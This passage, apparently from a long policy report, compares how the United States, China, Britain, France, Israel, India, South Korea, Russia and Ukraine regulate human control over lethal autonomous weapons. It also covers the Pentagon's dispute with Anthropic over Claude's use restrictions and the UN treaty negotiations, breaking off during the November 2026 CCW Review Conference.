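The "any lawful use" policy soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

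Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations, and both he and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which it denied. Reuters reported these statements in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

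Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and the courts have so far split on them. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasized. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained AI models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

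Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion upheld in September still stood as of that article, on November 20.

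The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* summarized the dispute as the Pentagon wanting the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but a customer can want that right without having a particular use in mind. Many armed forces would object to a supplier that could veto an operation. The dispute does show that American law leaves room for fully autonomous weapons. If the law already required a human in the loop, a contract for "any lawful use" would have kept Claude out of such weapons, and a separate ban on that use would have been mostly redundant.

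### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has been trying for several years to buy autonomous systems in large numbers. In August 2023, seven months after approving the revised directive, Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the August 2025 deadline the program had delivered only hundreds of systems, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command. In his letter, Gallego asked whether this group had any staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm.

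Production delays and the difficulty of making different companies' drones work together seem to have held Replicator back more than any rule about human judgment did. Many of the systems it bought, including small armed drones that an operator guides to the target, were also less autonomous than the name suggested.

A larger reorganization is under way. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The command would bring scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

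Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the timetable for creating the command. The planning team is to confer with Congress about new powers by December 31 and send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

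The memo describes the mission as building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", meaning destroying targets that cost more than the weapons used against them. Vincent doesn't report anything in the memo about who approves a shot. A command for "autonomous warfare" could spend most of its money on drones piloted by humans, so its creation is better evidence of how many machines the Pentagon wants than of how much autonomy it will give them.

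### How firmly the rules bind

The first argument that these rules are a serious constraint is a legal one. Congress has not enacted the directive's standard, but it has made the standard harder to abandon quietly. Under the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, the secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain it. He must also report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the newest requirement, within 30 days of issuing a waiver, he must give the committees the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's duration, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory. International humanitarian law and the duty to review new weapons for legality apply whatever the directive requires.

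Congress may go further. The Senate's defense bill for 2027 would require appropriate levels of human judgment when the military plans attacks with AI, though NOTUS notes that it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. The bill would also ban using AI to decide on nuclear launches and put some of the directive's testing rules into law. The House version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". In July, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the new rules' prospects as uncertain.

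A deputy secretary of defense issued Directive 3000.09, and the holder of that office can replace it. Existing statutes require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes and waivers, usually after the fact, but give the committees no veto. The notices can include classified annexes. If the Barrier Removal Board set aside the senior review under its own authority, the Pentagon might argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive and so required no notice to Congress. There is no public sign that this has happened.

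The speed of other changes in 2026 supports this more skeptical view. In a memo on counter-drone weapons dated November 5, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, and he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo was a corrected copy of guidance only weeks old and changed which lawyer handles completed legal reviews. The change was minor and lawyers still review the weapons, but it required only a memo.

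Skeptics are right that the Pentagon could drop "appropriate levels of human judgment" from its directive without breaking any law that names the phrase, but they may underestimate the resistance to doing so. The Pentagon would have to explain the change to congressional committees in which members of both parties want more control, and to commanders who don't want their own weapons to fire on them. This pressure mostly concerns how reliable and well supervised weapons are. It does much less to guarantee that a person approves each attack, which the directive has never required.

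### What this does to the contrast with China

United States policy does not require a human to approve every lethal strike, although such a rule is often attributed to it and is usually contrasted with a Chinese willingness to do without human approval. American forces may still keep a human in the loop for nearly all lethal strikes, out of caution, habit or the limits of the technology, but establishing that would require evidence of what they do in practice.

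The mistake makes ordinary Chinese behavior look like a departure from an American norm. If China fielded a ship-defense gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches, Directive 3000.09 would let the US military field an equivalent gun without the senior review. If China fielded a drone that hunts tanks with no data link, the US military could use an equivalent drone in war after two approvals or a waiver.

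A mistaken belief about current US policy can also affect future policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the policy has to include what adversaries are doing. If lawmakers think the United States has restricted itself and China hasn't, they will see loosening the directive as catching up, even though the directive already permits the weapons they fear China will build.

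The United States publishes its definitions, specifies which officials must approve a weapon, and requires the Pentagon to report to an elected legislature. It is more useful to ask whether China has equivalents than whether it has a human-in-the-loop rule, which the United States never adopted.

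## What Russia, Israel, Ukraine, Britain, France and India require

Of these six states, only Ukraine appears to require a person to verify each target, and the main evidence for its rule is a news article. The other five hold people responsible for what weapons do but do not rule out weapons that select their own targets.

The documents vary in quality. Britain publishes a directive comparable to the Pentagon's. France has an opinion from an ethics committee, and French diplomats now use its central distinction at the United Nations. For Russia, Israel and India, the best primary texts are statements to the UN, which governments write partly to influence negotiations. Such statements show what a state wants to remain free to do but are weaker evidence of the orders its officers receive.

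A hypothetical drone makes the standards easier to compare. An officer launches it with orders to attack any tank it finds in a ten-kilometer square over the next two hours. It has no data link after launch, so nobody can approve its attack or call it off. Under the American directive, it is an autonomous weapon and needs two senior approvals or a waiver.

### Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", but does not rule out AI in weapons. In a reply printed in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of governments' views, Britain explained that the type and timing of this involvement vary with the weapon, the surroundings and the risks. It added that qualified people must exercise judgment at many points in a weapon's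 life to "influence, direct or limit" what it does.

Limits on where and when a weapon operates count as human control, so an officer who confines a tank-hunting drone to one area for two hours has already exercised some control over it. That might be enough in an empty desert but too little over farmland, where the drone could mistake a tractor for a tank.

Britain also says that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners want in law. The United States avoids the phrase in its own policies and told the UN that a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties. The two allies' positions are closer than their wording suggests, because Britain asks for control "sufficient to satisfy our policies, ethical principles" and legal obligations, and it sets those policies itself.

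Britain's promise not to build certain weapons is similarly limited. It told the UN that it has no intention of developing weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. But if the ministry decides that one square and two hours are appropriate limits, the promise does not rule out the tank-hunting drone, although the Pentagon would still class it as autonomous.

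The UK Ministry of Defence's detailed rules are in JSP 936, a directive from November 2024. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the directive's five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In *JSP 936 Part 1*, the ministry declines to list forbidden designs, because the same idea can turn out well or badly depending on choices made during development. It accepts that some concept might be inherently unsafe or unethical, but thinks it "much more likely" that a concept will prove acceptable if developers follow the process.

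According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organization in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer and has to demonstrate that its systems address the ethical principles. These officers check the compliance of their own organizations' systems, whereas in the American review, officials outside the service that wants the weapon make the decision.

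Britain gives competition as its strategic reason for embracing AI. In its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the government argues that states committed to peace will need to embrace AI to keep the world stable. It sees no gap in existing law. In 2022 it proposed that states write a manual on how to apply that law to autonomous weapons (Anand and Puscas, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies*, 2023).

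### France

France draws the line at lethal weapons that can change how they operate beyond the framework people originally set. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, published in April 2021, calls these weapons fully autonomous. It distinguishes them from partially autonomous weapons, which remain under human control and can neither change their operation in this way nor take lethal initiatives on their own.

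A member of the committee explained in War on the Rocks that fully autonomous weapons were ethically unacceptable, but that partially autonomous ones, which bring both benefits and risks, could be acceptable under certain conditions. According to ActuIA, the defense ministry responded by condemning any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons.

By 2024 France had adopted this position at the UN. France (2024) described fully autonomous weapons as operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whereas commanders can give a partially autonomous weapon tasks to compute and carry out. In a French-language paper that year, France (2024) proposed that states renounce and ban fully autonomous weapons, but argued that other weapons with some autonomy did not require a ban.

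The tank-hunting drone would probably count as partially autonomous. It chooses which tank to attack, but a commander sets the task, the area and the time, and the drone cannot change them. So France has renounced much less than an American reader might think, and few commanders would want a weapon that ignores their limits anyway. The rule could matter more for weapons that keep learning after an army fields them. A drone that changed how it identifies tanks during a campaign might break the rule, depending on what its commander had approved.

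The committee reports to the defense minister and only advises, so the minister and the chain of command are responsible for enforcement. France stops short of a wider ban mostly because partial autonomy is useful in operations. In the French view, partial autonomy also leaves a commander who can answer for the result.

### Israel, India and South Korea

Israel appears to have no public counterpart to the British and American directives. It holds that international humanitarian law is sufficient for any future use of autonomous weapons. In its 2024 reply to the UN, it wrote that "there is no requirement under international law that refers to human control".

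Israel separates legal rules from ways of following them. The law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. Human control, predictability and reliability may help an army do this, but Israel thinks that making them rules in their own right would cause legal and practical problems. On this view, the legality of the tank-hunting drone's attack depends on where the officer sends the drone and what else is there, and the lack of a data link would not by itself make the attack unlawful.

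Ireland took the opposite view in the same UN collection, arguing that obeying the law requires value judgments about a particular situation and that machines cannot replace people in making them. The disagreement is largely about when people must make these judgments. The officer who launches the drone can judge beforehand that the square contains tanks and no civilians, but if a bus full of refugees then stops beside a tank, nobody is there to reconsider the attack.

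Israel listed practical safeguards in 2025, including legal reviews, a responsible chain of human command, and oversight by senior officials. It presented them as principles that many states share and did not say who applies them in Israel. It has also endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military AI. Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires parties to check that new weapons are lawful. Israel's strategic reasoning is that AI can serve both military necessity and humanitarian aims, and it wants any discussion to respect states' security needs.

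India also set out no national standard in its reply. It relies on conclusions that a UN expert group reached by consensus in 2023. The group agreed that control over these weapons is necessary to uphold international law. It also agreed that, where needed, states should limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and scale, and train its operators. The tank-hunting drone has limits of this kind, but the conclusions do not specify how tight such limits must be.

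India wants talks on autonomous weapons to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. It does not ask for a new treaty, and it opposes "parallel sets of rules" made elsewhere. It also argues that stigmatizing the technology would be a mistake, particularly for developing countries, and that states "inhabit differing security realities". India did not name its neighbors, but it has fought wars with China and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons.

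South Korea's view is close to Israel's. South Korea told the UN that some human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for obeying humanitarian law, because the need for it depends on the case. But it wants training and a responsible chain of human command throughout a weapon's life.

### Russia

In 2022 Russia adopted a concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Russia named the concept without quoting it, and wrote that a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to change how the weapon operates or switch it off. This is closer to having a human on the loop than in it. The upper-level system could also be another machine, so the wording does not guarantee even a human supervisor.

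Russia leaves the form of control to each state and insists that it need not be direct. Its list of methods includes limits on targets, area and duration, as do the conclusions India cites. It also includes quality control in production and greater reliability. By that standard, making a drone less likely to fail counts as improving control over it, even if nobody is watching it.

The tank-hunting drone might fall outside Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In 2024 Russia proposed that the term cover uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition" that work without any operator involvement, and a drone that destroys itself on impact is arguably ammunition.

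The latest statement, Russia (2026), lists timely intervention as a possible method of control but no longer says that every system should allow it. The omission may only reflect the paper's broader subject. Russia still considers new restrictions premature, as it did in Russia (2021), which opposed a binding treaty and a moratorium. It also objects to discussing "reliability" as an international standard because it considers the concept subjective, although its own list begins with greater reliability.

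Russia places responsibility on the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use. It accepts the duty to review new weapons under Article 36, but points out that the article neither explains how to do this nor obliges a state to share the results. Its 2025 submission refers to administrative documents and training programs but does not name anyone who could stop a weapon from entering service. The Defense Ministry has an AI department, but its job is to make weapons "more efficient and smarter", its head said in TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022).

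Vladimir Putin also gives military efficiency as the strategic reason for using AI. In December 2022, ten months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he called for more AI at all levels of military decision-making. He said recent experience had shown that the most effective weapons were those that work quickly and almost automatically, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022). TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* reports that Russia's armaments program for 2027 to 2036 provides for wide use of AI.

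These texts give some support to Robert Work's hypothesis that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state and by "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". On a charitable reading, Russia is concerned that hatred can lead soldiers to kill civilians. But conscience can also lead soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and Russia makes no exception for it. Britain, Israel and India also argue that the technology can improve compliance with the law, but in their replies they don't treat the operator's ethics as a source of error.

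### Perimeter

The usual example of Russian willingness to automate war is Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. The best-known description comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems.

1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
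3. If the sensors found them and communications with the leadership were dead, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker.
4. If the crew went ahead, special rockets flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

In this version, people decide twice, when they activate the system and when they launch the rockets. Yarynich said that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Horowitz noted that other accounts differ. Russia's statements to the UN on military AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not mention the system.

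Even a fully automatic Perimeter would be a poor guide to battlefield AI, because the two automate different decisions. Perimeter dealt with whether to launch missiles at targets planners had already chosen. A tank-hunting drone already has permission to attack and must identify what to hit. Recognition is harder for the drone, because a tractor is easier to mistake for a tank than any other event is for a nuclear war, but a mistake by Perimeter would have been far worse.

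Perimeter was also meant for use after the normal commanders were dead, whereas armies use battlefield AI while their commanders are alive and want to fight faster or with fewer soldiers. Guaranteed retaliation might even have made Soviet leaders more patient, since they could wait to see whether a warning was false without losing the ability to strike back. Britain prepares for the loss of its leaders less mechanically, by putting a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions on each of its nuclear missile submarines. Those letters are poor evidence of British drone policy, and Perimeter is not much better evidence of Russian drone policy.

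### Ukraine

Ukraine's reported rule is the strictest of the six. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes current Ministry of Defense rules that bar any weapon from operating with full autonomy and require a person to check the target late in the "interception". These rules would not allow the tank-hunting drone. Small Wars Journal (2026) also reports that Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement.

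Yet the UNITED24 article states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ministry has internal orders but no published policy. The word "interception" might mean the verification rule applies mainly to drones that chase other aircraft. Without a public text, outsiders can't tell which weapons the rule covers or who may grant exceptions.

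In a formal statement to the UN in 2025, Ukraine warned that an arms race could produce fully autonomous weapons and that relying too much on AI could lead to a loss of human control, but it did not say how much control is enough. It justified its own military AI by the right to self-defense against Russia's invasion.

Some Ukrainian officials want much more autonomy. Valery Churkin, a deputy defense minister, supported building fully autonomous systems that make their own decisions, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is betting on creating fully autonomous systems*. OECD's *Ukraine Plans AI-Driven Autonomous Combat Systems for Battlefield Use* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov and other officials announced plans for combat systems that can identify targets and maneuver independently. The cabinet has also allowed companies to train AI models for drones on real combat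 data. UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the defense minister at the time, saw autonomous systems as the future of war.

Most of this is compatible with keeping a human in the loop, since a drone that finds a tank by itself can still wait for a person to approve the attack. Fedorov described machines that would detect targets faster and "help make decisions". Tsvok, a Ukrainian official whose department works on military AI, said in an interview carried by Newsday that "it's not about reaching 100% autonomy". Soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* said that people still decide whether to attack. Churkin's plan is harder to reconcile with the reported rule, at least if "their own decisions" includes the decision to fire.

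Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 that the human-in-the-loop framework was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He also expects a state facing an existential threat to use whatever means it has. The ministry's rule will be hardest to follow where jamming cuts off the operator. According to an unconfirmed claim, Ukrainian drones already killed Russian soldiers without any human oversight in a test two years earlier.

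### How the standards compare

A state's political system does not reliably predict its standard for human control. Israel is a democracy and Russia is not, but both consider existing law sufficient and reject human control as a separate legal test. Russia's stated position is slightly stricter, because it calls human control an important limitation. Ukraine and Israel are both democracies at war, but Ukraine reportedly wants a person to verify targets, while Israel recognizes no general legal requirement of human control. Britain and South Korea both joined the United States in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons in 2023, but Britain considers human involvement always necessary and South Korea does not.

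How much a state has to give up may matter more. Some of the strictest language in the UN collection comes from countries with small armed forces. Moldova argued that a human should decide in each case whether lethal force is legitimate, and Ireland wanted people to have full control of autonomous weapons and be able to interrupt them. Ukraine is an exception, since few armies need autonomy more. Its dependence on Western support may partly explain its position. Britain's defense ministry, for example, helps fund Tsvok's department.

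A Chinese policy that let supervised weapons choose their own targets would fall well within the range of these standards. The table includes the United States for reference. The table's last column is an inference from the texts, because none of these governments has published a decision on such a drone.

| State | Main text | Standard for human involvement | Who checks | Reason given | Tank-hunting drone with no data link |
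|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Senior Pentagon officials, with reports to Congress | Weapons should carry out commanders' intentions | Allowed after two approvals or a waiver |
| Britain | 2022 policy and JSP 936 (2024) | "Context-appropriate human involvement", resulting in meaningful human control | Responsible AI officers within the ministry | Stability in a competitive world | Allowed if the ministry judges the limits appropriate |
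| France | Ethics opinion (2021) and UN papers (2024) | No weapon outside human control and the chain of command | The minister and commanders, with advice from the ethics committee | Military benefits with a responsible commander | Probably allowed as "partially autonomous" |
| Israel | UN statements (2024, 2025) | No separate requirement of human control; existing law applies | Legal reviewers and senior officials, not named | Military necessity and better compliance with the law | Depends on the place and circumstances of the attack |
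| India | UN statement (2024) | Control as needed to comply with the law, through limits and training | Not stated | Different security conditions; access to technology | Probably allowed with tight enough limits |
| South Korea | UN statement (2024) | Human involvement "not necessarily a requirement"; depends on the case | Not stated | Existing legal principles are what matter | Depends on the case |
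| Russia | 2022 concept and UN statements (2024–2026) | Human control in a form each state chooses, not necessarily direct | The official who orders the weapon's use is responsible; no reviewer named | Speed, accuracy and fewer human errors | Probably allowed; may count as ammunition |
| Ukraine | Ministry rules, known from press reports | A human verifies targets in the final stages; no fully autonomous operation | The ministry, by an unpublished procedure | Self-defense against Russia | Not allowed under the reported rule |

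## What governments have said and voted for in negotiations

China has explained its views on autonomous weapons mainly at the UN, in the expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Since 2016 it has supported some kind of binding treaty, unlike the United States and Russia. But China proposes to ban only weapons that hardly any army would want, and its conditions for starting negotiations could delay a treaty indefinitely.

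### China's proposals from 2016 to 2022

In December 2016, at the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, China supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The 1995 protocol had required China to give something up, because a Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser, the ZM-87, that year.

In a more specific position paper for the expert group's April 2018 session, China defined lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous weapons with five basic traits. At the session, its delegates called for a short protocol against using these weapons but said they did not want to ban development. The blinding-laser protocol similarly prohibits use and transfer but not research. Under a ban on use alone, an army could design, test and store the weapons so that they were ready on the first day of a war. China's proposal would also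 have allowed its air force's contest for autonomous drone swarms. Elsa Kania pointed out that the air force published details of the contest on the same day that the delegates spoke.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five traits but now used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It proposed that states prohibit these and regulate a second category, "acceptable" autonomous weapons, with each country deciding on its own measures.

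China uses two categories because, it argues, autonomy at some steps of the kill chain need not cause indiscriminate harm, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defense. It divides the chain into observation, orientation, decision and action. China also wants the expert group to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. The Pentagon's directive makes similar distinctions when it exempts some weapons from senior review.

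### Would the ban cover a drone that can be recalled?

Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to patrol a border. The drone finds and attacks military vehicles by itself, while the officer watches a video feed and can call it back. The table compares this drone with the tank-hunting drone that has no data link after launch.

| Trait of an "unacceptable" weapon | What China means by it | Drone that can be recalled | Tank-hunting drone with no data link |
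|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| No human control | No person intervenes at any point in the task | No, because the officer can step in | Yes, unless setting the area and time counts as control |
| No means of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No, if it can recognize tanks |
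| Uncontrolled evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | No | No |

If a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, the ban covers neither drone. China's text is not entirely clear about whether it must. In paragraph 11, China writes that the traits of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to" the five, which could mean that other traits might also make a weapon unacceptable, or that an unacceptable weapon needs these five and perhaps more. But in paragraph 12, China proposes a treaty against weapons with "all of the five characteristics". One trait can't be enough, because lethality is on the list and every rifle is lethal. The Lieber Institute commentary also reads the traits as cumulative, and finds that China kept this threshold through the expert group's 2025 sessions.

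The recallable drone could even count as acceptable, since China's conditions for acceptable weapons describe a human on the loop. China allows these weapons "a high degree of autonomy" if they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with international humanitarian law.

The tank-hunting drone fits neither category. The proposed treaty would not ban it, because it lacks the last two traits, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it after launch. Read literally, China's standard is stricter here than Directive 3000.09, which could permit such a drone. But China's paper, like other states' UN papers, is weak evidence of the orders commanders receive.

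Jamming creates a similar problem for the recallable drone, because the officer can no longer suspend the attack if an enemy cuts the link. The drone would still fit the idea behind China's standard if it flew home on losing contact, but not if it kept looking for targets to attack. The working paper doesn't discuss this difference, which is likely to matter a great deal in a war.

China's proposed ban would change very little, because humanitarian law already forbids weapons that kill regardless of their target, and few commanders would want a weapon they can't stop. France's proposed ban is also narrow, but wider than China's because it is not limited to indiscriminate weapons.

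According to the Lieber Institute commentary, weapons that do not have all five traits could still fail to recognize civilians in a crowded place, and it could be hard to say who was responsible. China could reply that such a weapon is unacceptable because it would break humanitarian law, but someone has to establish that before the weapon enters service. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review new weapons. The commentary finds that China reveals very little about how it does this, and that other major powers are not much more open.

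The same commentary describes China's position as support for "meaningful human control", but in the 2022 paper China used only "human control" and "necessary human-machine interaction". The absence of "meaningful" may not matter much, as states have never agreed on what the word means.

### "When the conditions are mature"

Chinese diplomats have since mostly repeated the general principle rather than refined it. In October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN that relevant weapons "should remain under human control". By April 2025, the ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) used the wording "must be under human control" and called humans the "final subject of responsibility".

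In October 2025, China said it favored negotiating a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature", according to the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). China wants states to agree first on how to characterize the weapons and what the rules would cover. There is a reasonable case for this order, because a ban on undefined weapons would be hard to obey. But definition and scope are among the hardest things to negotiate, so China is asking states to settle much of the treaty before talks on it begin.

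In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, and the Dutch chair developed these in a "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In its October 2025 statement China welcomed the group's progress but did not accept that conditions were right for negotiations.

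A paper that China (2025) submitted to that November's meeting of CCW members mentions neither human control nor a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In it, China calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and hopes for "substantive progress as soon as possible". The omissions probably mean little, because the paper covers the whole convention, with more space given to clearing landmines than to AI, and China had repeated its conditional support for a treaty only a month earlier.

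### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again some weeks later. The resolutions are not binding, but governments have to take a public position on them, and no country has a veto.

In November 2023, the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, with 164 votes in favor, 5 against and 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted no and China abstained, while the United States did neither, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. After the vote, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must never fully control decisions to kill or harm people, as reported in the United Nations' *First Committee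 Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports a similar result the following year, with 161 in favor, 3 against and 13 abstentions. Russia again voted no, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected in its *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that the resolution pursued an "unacceptable goal".

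In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against that year's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly's First Committee approved the resolution on November 6 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The often-quoted figure of 156 comes from this committee vote. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The six votes against came from Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China abstained both times, and Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also abstained in the full Assembly.

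China's abstention is odd if one takes its statements at face value. The resolution asked CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which is roughly the sequence China says it wants, in the forum it prefers. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, was disappointed by how modest the text was. The vote alone doesn't show why China abstained. It may have disliked the reference to the Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty, it may not want the Assembly involved in CCW business, or it may prefer to avoid siding with either the majority or the opponents.

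China abstained in both the 2023 and 2025 votes, while the United States changed its position. The votes therefore don't show China moving away from human control while the United States defends it.

Two other votes on the same day in December 2025 show that a state's vote can be a poor guide to its policy. One resolution, which demanded human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not vote against it. The other resolution arranged informal talks on military AI more broadly and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United Nations does not list China among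 the opponents or abstainers, so China either voted in favor or did not vote.

On October 29, 2026, the First Committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States and Russia again voted no, as did Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Løvold does not name the abstainers.

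### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, to decide what should follow the expert group's work. They had before them two proposals to negotiate a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

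Trouble began over procedure. The day before the opening, Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers such as the European Union taking the floor. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. The fullest account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, from a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, and some of his details come from hallway conversations and a closed room. He follows the text in stages:

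1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.
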